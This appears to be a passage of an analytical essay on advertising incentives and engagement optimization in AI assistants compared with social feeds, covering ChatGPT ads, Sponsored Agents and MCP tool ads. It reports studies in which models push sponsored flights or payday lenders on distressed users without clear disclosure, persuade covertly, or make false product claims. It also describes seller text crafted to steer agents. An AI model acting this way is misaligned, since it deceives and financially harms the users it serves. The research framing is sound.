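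An extra message may also have earned less than the average one. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that OpenAI had turned to two advertising-technology companies to fill empty ad space. If OpenAI already has more ad space than ads to fill it, more conversation doesn't necessarily bring in more money.

OpenAI's advertising goals, if met, would change this. It aimed for $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). In October, OpenAI put its weekly audience at 1.2 billion people in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). With that audience, $100 billion a year would be about $7 per user per month, or 2.3 cents per message at 300 messages a month, which is close to the invented figure of two cents.

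The way advertisers pay affects what kind of use is worth having. By August, most campaigns paid by the click or aimed at outcomes such as purchases. Income from a message therefore depends on three things:

income per message = P(ad shown) × P(click, if shown) × price per click

If one message in five carries an ad, one ad in a hundred gets a click and a click costs $1, the average message earns 0.2 cents. A company can increase its ad income by getting people to talk more, or to talk about things they might buy. Under the launch rules, a long conversation about loneliness or grief earns nothing from ads if OpenAI's filters recognise that it is about mental health. Selecting for advertising income would therefore favour shopping advice over companionship, which is a different danger from the one Russell described.

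### How far the separation goes

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and the design of its system supports the promise. According to EconoTimes, the models and code that handle ads are separate from those that write the answers. Software turns the conversation into search queries to look for ads that might match, and a language model interprets the chat and selects candidates. The system then checks the ads for eligibility, relevance and engagement, and an auction decides the placement and price. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad, which appears below the answer.

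The advertising system is itself a recommender, so the precedent applies to it directly. The answering model is the harder case.

The separation should prevent advertisers from buying favorable mentions in answers. But advertising could still affect which version of the answering model OpenAI releases. Suppose two versions give equally good advice about living in a small flat, but one more often ends by mentioning storage furniture. Users ask about the furniture, ads for it appear below, and income rises, even though the ad system and the answering model share no code. If advertising income counts in the launch decision, OpenAI will tend to keep that version. Krueger and colleagues studied this kind of outer loop.

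OpenAI did not rule this out in either its February or its August announcement. It did say that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user. If OpenAI applied that principle to launch decisions as well as training, it could not choose a version for the income it brings in.

OpenAI also has a reason to protect people's trust. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said advertising would make them less willing to use personalization. In March, OpenAI reported that its advertising test had not affected its measures of trust. Those measures could miss a gradual change in the answers, especially one that users liked.

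On 16 September, OpenAI announced a test of an ad format called Sponsored Agents (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). Users who click on an ad can ask a chatbot sponsored by the advertiser about the advertiser's products. *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026) reports that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's original chat. Some American advertisers were taking part in the test.

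Separation offers less protection here because the model that talks to the user acts on the advertiser's behalf. If OpenAI or an advertiser tunes such an agent on clicks or purchases, the tuning directly selects for sales talk that produces them. When El and Zou trained models this way on simulated customers, the models made false claims about products somewhat more often.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

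Other companies have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares the companies' official statements as of May 2026. Anthropic had pledged to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads. It said that users would not see sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers would not influence Claude's responses, and that the responses would not include third-party product placements users had not asked for.

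Google placed ads above and below AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, and in some markets inside them. The ads came from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns. Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of ads in the separate Gemini app.

Meta had not disclosed any paid placement inside conversations with Meta AI, but it said it might use those conversations to personalize ads elsewhere on its platforms. Meta can therefore earn money from a chat about hiking when the user later opens Instagram and sees an ad for boots. The owner of an assistant without ads can still have an advertising incentive if it sells ads elsewhere.

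Qiu and Mei knew of no company that publicly sold space in the text of a generated answer. They distinguish mentioning a product from three less visible kinds of influence: framing information in a seller's favour, steering what users do, and shaping what they want. The companies' labels and boundaries mainly cover product mentions. A label lets users discount an ad for a new mattress, but they can't do the same when an answer omits the reasons to keep their old one.

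### Models told to favour a sponsor

Commercial influence on an assistant's answers can work against the user. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as booking assistants on a travel site with sponsoring airlines. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai and could choose between two flights on similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700. The instructions gently encouraged the models to favour sponsors, and most recommended the more expensive flight.

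*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on twelve models, two of them from the original study. The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. The two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, did so in 53%. These percentages depend on which model classified the replies. For the same open-weight replies, two other classifiers gave averages of 65% and 71%.

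Some other results are more troubling. When the user named the cheaper airline and asked to book it, GPT-4o brought up the sponsored one in 79 of 100 trials, usually without clearly disclosing the sponsorship. In another test, the operator told the model to promote payday lenders, which offer small, expensive loans, and the user described being in financial distress. Both OpenAI models mentioned the lenders every time. The researchers counted mentions by keyword, which would include warnings about the lenders, but a manual check suggested that few were warnings.

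Maier and colleagues then tried short additions to the user's message. The most effective was a request to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It reduced sponsored recommendations to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for the two OpenAI models. The paper's title credits the table, but asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight reduced the rate almost as far, to 2.4% for the open-weight models. The researchers did not test the table without the price instruction, so that instruction may explain most of the reduction.

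An operator instruction to act only for the customer had a smaller effect, lowering GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%. Users can therefore protect themselves well if they suspect the problem and know what to ask.

### Persuasion in conversation

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

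| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books shown first and described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat in which the model tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat in which the model tried to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

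The accuracy figures count people who noticed no bias as zero. Random choice would have produced about 20% sponsored books.

The model's arguments influenced choices far more than the placement of sponsored books did. The groups in the second and third rows used the same chat interface, with sponsored books in the same prominent position, but only the third group's model argued for them. Its arguments raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points, whereas moving from a search page to a chat with good placement raised it by 4 points, which could be chance. Labels lowered the share from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

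The harm to these participants was probably small. People who had encountered the persuasive versions were about as likely as the others to keep their book rather than exchange it for a dollar. After they learned which books the researchers had promoted, the share who kept them fell by about five percentage points. It is also easier to talk someone into a free novel than a loan.

ChatGPT's standard ads, which are labeled and appear below the answer, resemble the placement conditions more than the persuasive ones. A Sponsored Agent that argued for its sponsor's products would be closer to the fourth row.

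### Obedience and selection

In both sets of experiments, an operator told the model whom to favour and the model complied. Nobody had trained these models on the sponsor's sales. The results therefore don't show that repeated tuning for revenue leads a model to favour sponsors without an instruction.

In a test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Maier and colleagues varied the airline's commission and the user's wealth. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. Selection on commission income would probably favour a model that pushed harder when the commission was higher. This model seems instead to have followed a general request to favour sponsors, mainly when the user could afford it.

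The success of the table prompt is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because behaviour that models learn from rewards can also depend on the prompt. For example, the models in *Countdown-Code* almost stopped using a loophole once a hint was removed.

The experiments do show differences in persuasion large enough for a company to select on. The gap between neutral and persuasive chat in Salvi and colleagues' study is so large that an A/B test with about 30 people per group would usually detect it. Without retraining the model, a shop could write twenty sets of instructions for its assistant, none of which mentioned persuasion, and keep the one with the highest sales. If one set happened to produce more forceful arguments for expensive products, the shop would probably choose it without knowing why it worked.

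### Whether the source of revenue predicts optimization

Subscriptions do not prevent a company from seeking engagement, and OpenAI is the best example. In April 2025, when ChatGPT had no advertising, OpenAI was already using return visits to help choose between versions. Its subscription business gave it other reasons to want people to come back.

The source of revenue still matters despite the counterexample. Under a flat fee, each extra message adds cost but no revenue, whereas a large advertising business would give OpenAI a reason to want more messages from its non-paying users, who are the great majority. Falling costs per answer also weaken the incentive to limit use. The difference between assistants and feeds was therefore real in 2025, but it is shrinking.

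How a company earns revenue probably helps more in predicting which faults its assistant will develop than whether it will develop any. Selecting for subscription renewals could reward making users attached to the assistant, and trying to save computing could reward answers that stop too soon. Being paid per click could reward steering conversations toward things to buy, and being paid by the amount of text could reward padding.

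Researchers could test the prediction about advertising by asking each new version of ChatGPT the same thousand everyday questions and counting the answers that mention buying something. Comparing the free plan with the ad-free plans would not be enough, because if both use the same model, any influence from advertising would also affect the answers paying subscribers get. A rising count would not prove that ad income was responsible, since OpenAI has also been adding shopping features. If the count stayed flat as advertising grew, that would be fairly good evidence that the separation between ads and answers was working.

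## Who makes the content: outside creators or the model itself

Creators adapt to a feed's ranking, so part of the optimizing happens outside the recommender. When a company retrains an assistant, it directly changes the system that writes the responses.

### What creators add to a feed

Suppose a new ranking rule gives angry posts twice the exposure of other posts. At first, the feed can promote only the angry posts that people were already writing. Creators then notice from their view counts that angry posts do well, and some write more of them. The feed now has more angry posts to promote, and the next batch of training data contains more clicks on them. Narayanan gives a similar account of how advertisers came to supply pictures of toenail fungus.

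If angry posts make up a share s of everything people post, and ranking multiplies their exposure by m, then

share of views = m × s / (m × s + 1 − s)

With s at 5% and m at 2, angry posts get 9.5% of views. If creators respond by raising the share of angry posts to 10%, those posts get 18.2% of views. In this example, the creators' response adds more than the ranking rule did alone.

The usual experiments, which change individual users' feeds, would miss part of the effect. Moving one user to a chronological feed lowers that user's share from 18.2% only to 10%, because the chronological feed draws on the same creators. The experiment measures a difference of 8.2 percentage points, although the rule and the creators' response together raised the share by 13.2 points. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram used this design, so they cannot rule out effects that come from changes in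 what creators make.

### When one model does the writing

Creators need time to learn what a recommender rewards, but a developer can change an assistant's output directly through training. Meta's models trained to earn heart reactions picked up needless goodbyes within a day or two. A model can also tailor its text to a few people, whereas a creator usually needs an audience big enough to justify the work. Williams and colleagues' assistant, for example, singled out 2% of simulated users.

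Faults also spread differently when a single model produces all the content. Suppose 1,000 creators have equal audiences, and each has a 1% chance of picking up some harmful habit. If they act independently, about ten will pick it up, and about 1% of the audience will be exposed. A single model with the same 1% chance will usually expose nobody, but one time in a hundred it will expose everybody. The average exposure is the same, but the single model's worst case is far worse. Real creators copy one another, so they aren't fully independent, but they seldom all make the same mistake at the same time.

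A developer can examine its own model much more easily than a platform can examine its many outside creators. Meta, for example, could compare ten versions of its assistant on the same prompts. A platform could ask its creators what they would post under a different ranking rule, but their answers would be less direct evidence. A live test of a new assistant also includes the whole change in content, while a test of a new ranking on 1% of users barely changes what creators post.

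A change to an assistant is also easier to undo. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day. Facebook could change a ranking weight just as quickly, but creators would keep the audiences and habits they had built under the old weight, and those who earned a living under it would have reason to object. Assistants have no such creators, though their users may object, as some did to GPT-5's cooler tone.

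### A recommender that generates codes

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that works much like a language model. The system represents each video as a three-part code. It takes in a user's history and generates the next code one part at a time, as a chatbot generates words. But each code refers to a video that somebody has already uploaded, so the model doesn't create the content it recommends.

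Kuaishou trains the model on users' reactions. It compares how long someone watched a video with how long the same person watched others of similar length, so that long videos don't score higher just for being long. It treats the top quarter of videos in each batch as good examples and videos that users mark with "dislike" as bad ones, and leaves the rest out of training.

In a one-week A/B test on 5% of traffic, time spent rose by 0.467% in the main Kuaishou app and 0.741% in its Lite version, compared with an earlier model that already generated codes. The gains are small, but the two apps serve 400 million people a day.

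The new model handled only some of the requests in that test. Engineers then had it handle every request in a separate 1% group. Time spent rose again, by 0.405% in the main app and 0.958% in Lite, and comments rose by 29% in the main app. But views of "cold-start" videos, which are too new to have much of a viewing record, fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in Lite. The engineers call this trend concerning, so they presumably didn't plan it. We don't know whether the drop helped to raise time spent.

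The fall in views also shows why a feed is harder to test when outside creators supply its videos. The test covered only 1% of users, so the creators of those new videos could still reach the other 99%. If Kuaishou gave the model all its traffic and the fall persisted, some creators might stop uploading or start copying established hits. The test could not measure the resulting change in the stock of videos.

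Kuaishou's engineers argue that training on real reactions avoids reward hacking. It does remove one kind, because the recommender can no longer exploit errors in a reward model's predictions, but watch time can still rise for reasons that users don't value. The choice of reward also affected results in the main app, where training on a reward model that combined several goals raised comments by 15.5%, while training mostly on watch time raised them by 0.9% and increased time spent slightly more.

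### Feeds of AI-generated video

In September 2025 Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed of AI-generated clips, Meta's Vibes and OpenAI's Sora app. Both recommended videos based on what a person had engaged with before, Fortune (2025) reported. The model produced each video, but the idea still came from a user, who typed a prompt or remixed another person's clip. According to Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, the main attraction for people who loved Sora was making clips.

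In its launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here*, OpenAI acknowledged concerns about "RL-sloptimized feeds", meaning feeds of low-quality content tuned by reinforcement learning. It said that it was not optimizing for time spent, and that Sora would favour accounts the user followed or interacted with and videos likely to inspire users to make their own. Users could also instruct the recommender in plain language.

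OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) said that the feed's ranking could still use views, likes, comments and remixes, and that OpenAI could remove low-quality posts made mainly as "engagement bait". OpenAI evidently expected some users to make clips to rank well, even though its own model generated every clip.

Because OpenAI owned that model, it could refuse to generate harmful videos, a control that an ordinary platform lacks. But deepfakes of celebrities, political leaders and historical figures soon filled the app despite OpenAI's restrictions, according to Ubergizmo (2026). People had asked for these videos, so tuning for engagement isn't needed to explain them.

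Sora did not last long enough to show what years of tuning would do. Its monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November 2025 to about 1.1 million in February, according to Appfigures estimates cited by Ubergizmo. In March, OpenAI announced it would close the app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a narrower focus and the amount of computing Sora used. The app and website closed on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

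Meta was still expanding in February, when it was testing Vibes as a separate app, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). Meta also said that people had generated three times as much content in its AI app in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier. Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed* (2026) found this somewhat misleading, since Vibes had not existed a year earlier. The figure also measures how much people made, not whether anyone wanted to watch it.

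A service could remove the outside creator by generating a clip for each viewer without a prompt and training the video model on watch time. Taobao already does something similar with search suggestions, but those are only a few words long, and making a separate video for every viewer would cost far more. OpenAI's description of Sora covers the ranking of finished clips and does not mention training the video model on their success.

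### Feeds that take instructions

Other recommenders have moved toward assistants by letting users say what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, added one term to the usual ranking formula:

score = usual score + w × predicted fit with the request

A language model judged how well films matched a large set of simulated requests, and the researchers trained a faster model to reproduce its judgements. Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, then spent eight minutes using genre and decade filters to find films and eight minutes using the filters plus written requests. On seven-point scales, written requests raised their sense of control from 4.4 to 5.4 and their satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7. The share of recommended films they had already seen fell from 15% to 5%.

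Participants marked 16% of the films as interesting with written requests and 14% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Carroll and colleagues describe this as better control without lower engagement, but a moderate drop could easily go undetected in a study of 19 film enthusiasts. They also set w to 0.995, so the request almost entirely determined the order of the films. A commercial platform would probably choose w by A/B test. If it judged the test by engagement, the same selection that shaped the old feed could reduce the request's influence.

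Meta has tested a related system on a much larger scale. Xu and colleagues built a feed that can take typed or spoken requests, but their live test used only buttons. A language model examined a post and wrote specific reasons for wanting less of it, which users could tap instead of a fixed option such as "spam". Users picked the model's reasons 76% of the time. Over several months, adult users in the United States and Canada dismissed 1.70% fewer posts and disliked 2.74% fewer, while a measure of interest in new subjects rose by 0.16%.

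None of the three measures improved significantly in a version that offered the buttons without reranking the feed. The full system uses what people say about posts to remove some candidates and reorder others. It still mixes in the usual engagement predictions, and it does little for the many people who never use the controls.

Both systems give a feed more explicit feedback, which narrows one of its differences from an assistant, but the feed still can't write content. When asked for films with a green ogre, CTRL-Rec returned two *Shrek* films and then *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*, whereas an assistant could write a new story about an ogre.

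### Writing for the assistant

Assistants have come to rely more on outside content. An assistant that searches the web or shops for a user depends on text that other people wrote. A website owner may want the assistant to cite their site, and a seller may want it to choose their product.

*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer et al., 2026) cites controlled experiments in which promotional wording, sponsored tags and list positions changed which products and tools AI agents chose. The experimenters designed the advertisements themselves. Their results show that a seller could gain by adapting its text, but not how many sellers have done so.

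A seller could adapt much faster than a video creator. Suppose it writes twenty descriptions of a kettle and tests each one by asking an assistant 200 times which kettle to buy. The 4,000 queries would cost $40 at one cent each, and the test needs no customers. The seller then keeps the description that wins most often. Because the seller tests only how often each description wins, this metric-driven iteration could favour a false or misleading one. El and Zou's experiments suggest that a language model could also write the descriptions.

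Because so many people use the same few models, wording that manipulates one model's output can work in many conversations. This uniformity makes an assistant easier for its developer to correct, but also a more rewarding target for manipulation.

### Ads that arrive through tools

Advertisements can also enter an assistant's answer through its tools. Many assistants call outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that lets a server describe its tools to a model and return results. Some results contain paid or commission-earning links. The model receives these results before the user does, so it determines whether the user sees the advertisement and any label attached to it. ChatGPT's own advertisements, by contrast, appear below the answer.

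Pouryousef and colleagues measured how common this was in November 2026. They compiled a list of servers from software registries, security-certificate records, directories and configuration files on GitHub. Of 332,130 remote addresses, 101,363 responded without a login and listed their tools. The researchers sent test queries to about 355,000 tools that only retrieve information, then used language models to check suspected advertisements against a common set of definitions.

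They found evidence of advertising on 579 of the open addresses, or 0.57%, and on 226 of these the advertisements appeared in the results themselves. Among 122,656 software packages that users run on their own computers, only 52 served advertisements. These are minimum figures because they could not check servers behind a login. The figures also count servers rather than use, so one popular shopping tool could matter more than thousands of rarely used servers.

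The advertisements come from scattered sources. The researchers identified 173 advertising networks aimed at AI agents, but only 10 server descriptions mentioned one. Operators had inserted the links themselves on about half of the 226 servers that returned advertisements, mostly using affiliate links that pay a commission. The researchers could not tell who had inserted 42% of the advertisements whose origin they tried to trace.

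Most advertisements gave the model little help in recognising them:

| What the advertisement disclosed | Share of 6,499 advertisements |
|---|---|
| The advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| The commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| An explicit sponsored label | 9.3% |
| Separation from ordinary results | 6.5% |
| Why it had been selected | 5.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

Nearly two-thirds of the links also hid their destination. The advertisements varied with the request. Two identical queries returned advertisements with an average overlap of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, changing the topic lowered the overlap by 0.42, and changing only the intent, for instance by asking to buy something, lowered it by 0.40. But changing the topic made no difference for 45% of the tools.

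Matching an advertisement to a query is ordinary design, and the measurements don't show that operators have used agents' choices to tune their text. Many could start doing so, because almost half of the links pass through the operator's own domain, where the operator can count clicks and compare wordings.

Training could add a second problem. If users give lower ratings to answers that mention a sponsor, training on those ratings will favour answers that leave the label out, even if the developer never wanted that. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that each item in a tool's results carry a standard advertising field, which the app would display whatever the model wrote. This would work only if operators filled in the field honestly, though an app could check it against affiliate codes in the links.

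### Where outside supply returns

An assistant still relies on outside suppliers when it has to find something, such as a flight, a kettle, a news report or another tool. The model writes the answer, but some of the persuasion may come from a seller. A developer can separate the seller's influence from the model's by giving the model the same products twice, once with the sellers' descriptions and once with only the specifications. A preference that disappears without the descriptions came from the sellers' text, while one that remains probably comes from the model or from a real difference between the products.

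Outside creators can supply much less of the content when an answer draws mainly on what the user has said. No seller writes the material for advice about a quarrel, comments on a poem or a conversation about loneliness. The clearest faults in tuned assistants have appeared in this kind of work or in the model's own actions. Flattery, needless goodbyes and Composer's broken tool calls did not require outside creators.

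Restoring an earlier model removes a flattering habit that came from training, though some users may miss it. A rollback may not help when the problem comes from outside content. If a shopping assistant has been choosing kettles for their promotional wording, that wording will still be on the sellers' pages, and the sellers can test new descriptions against whichever model is in use.
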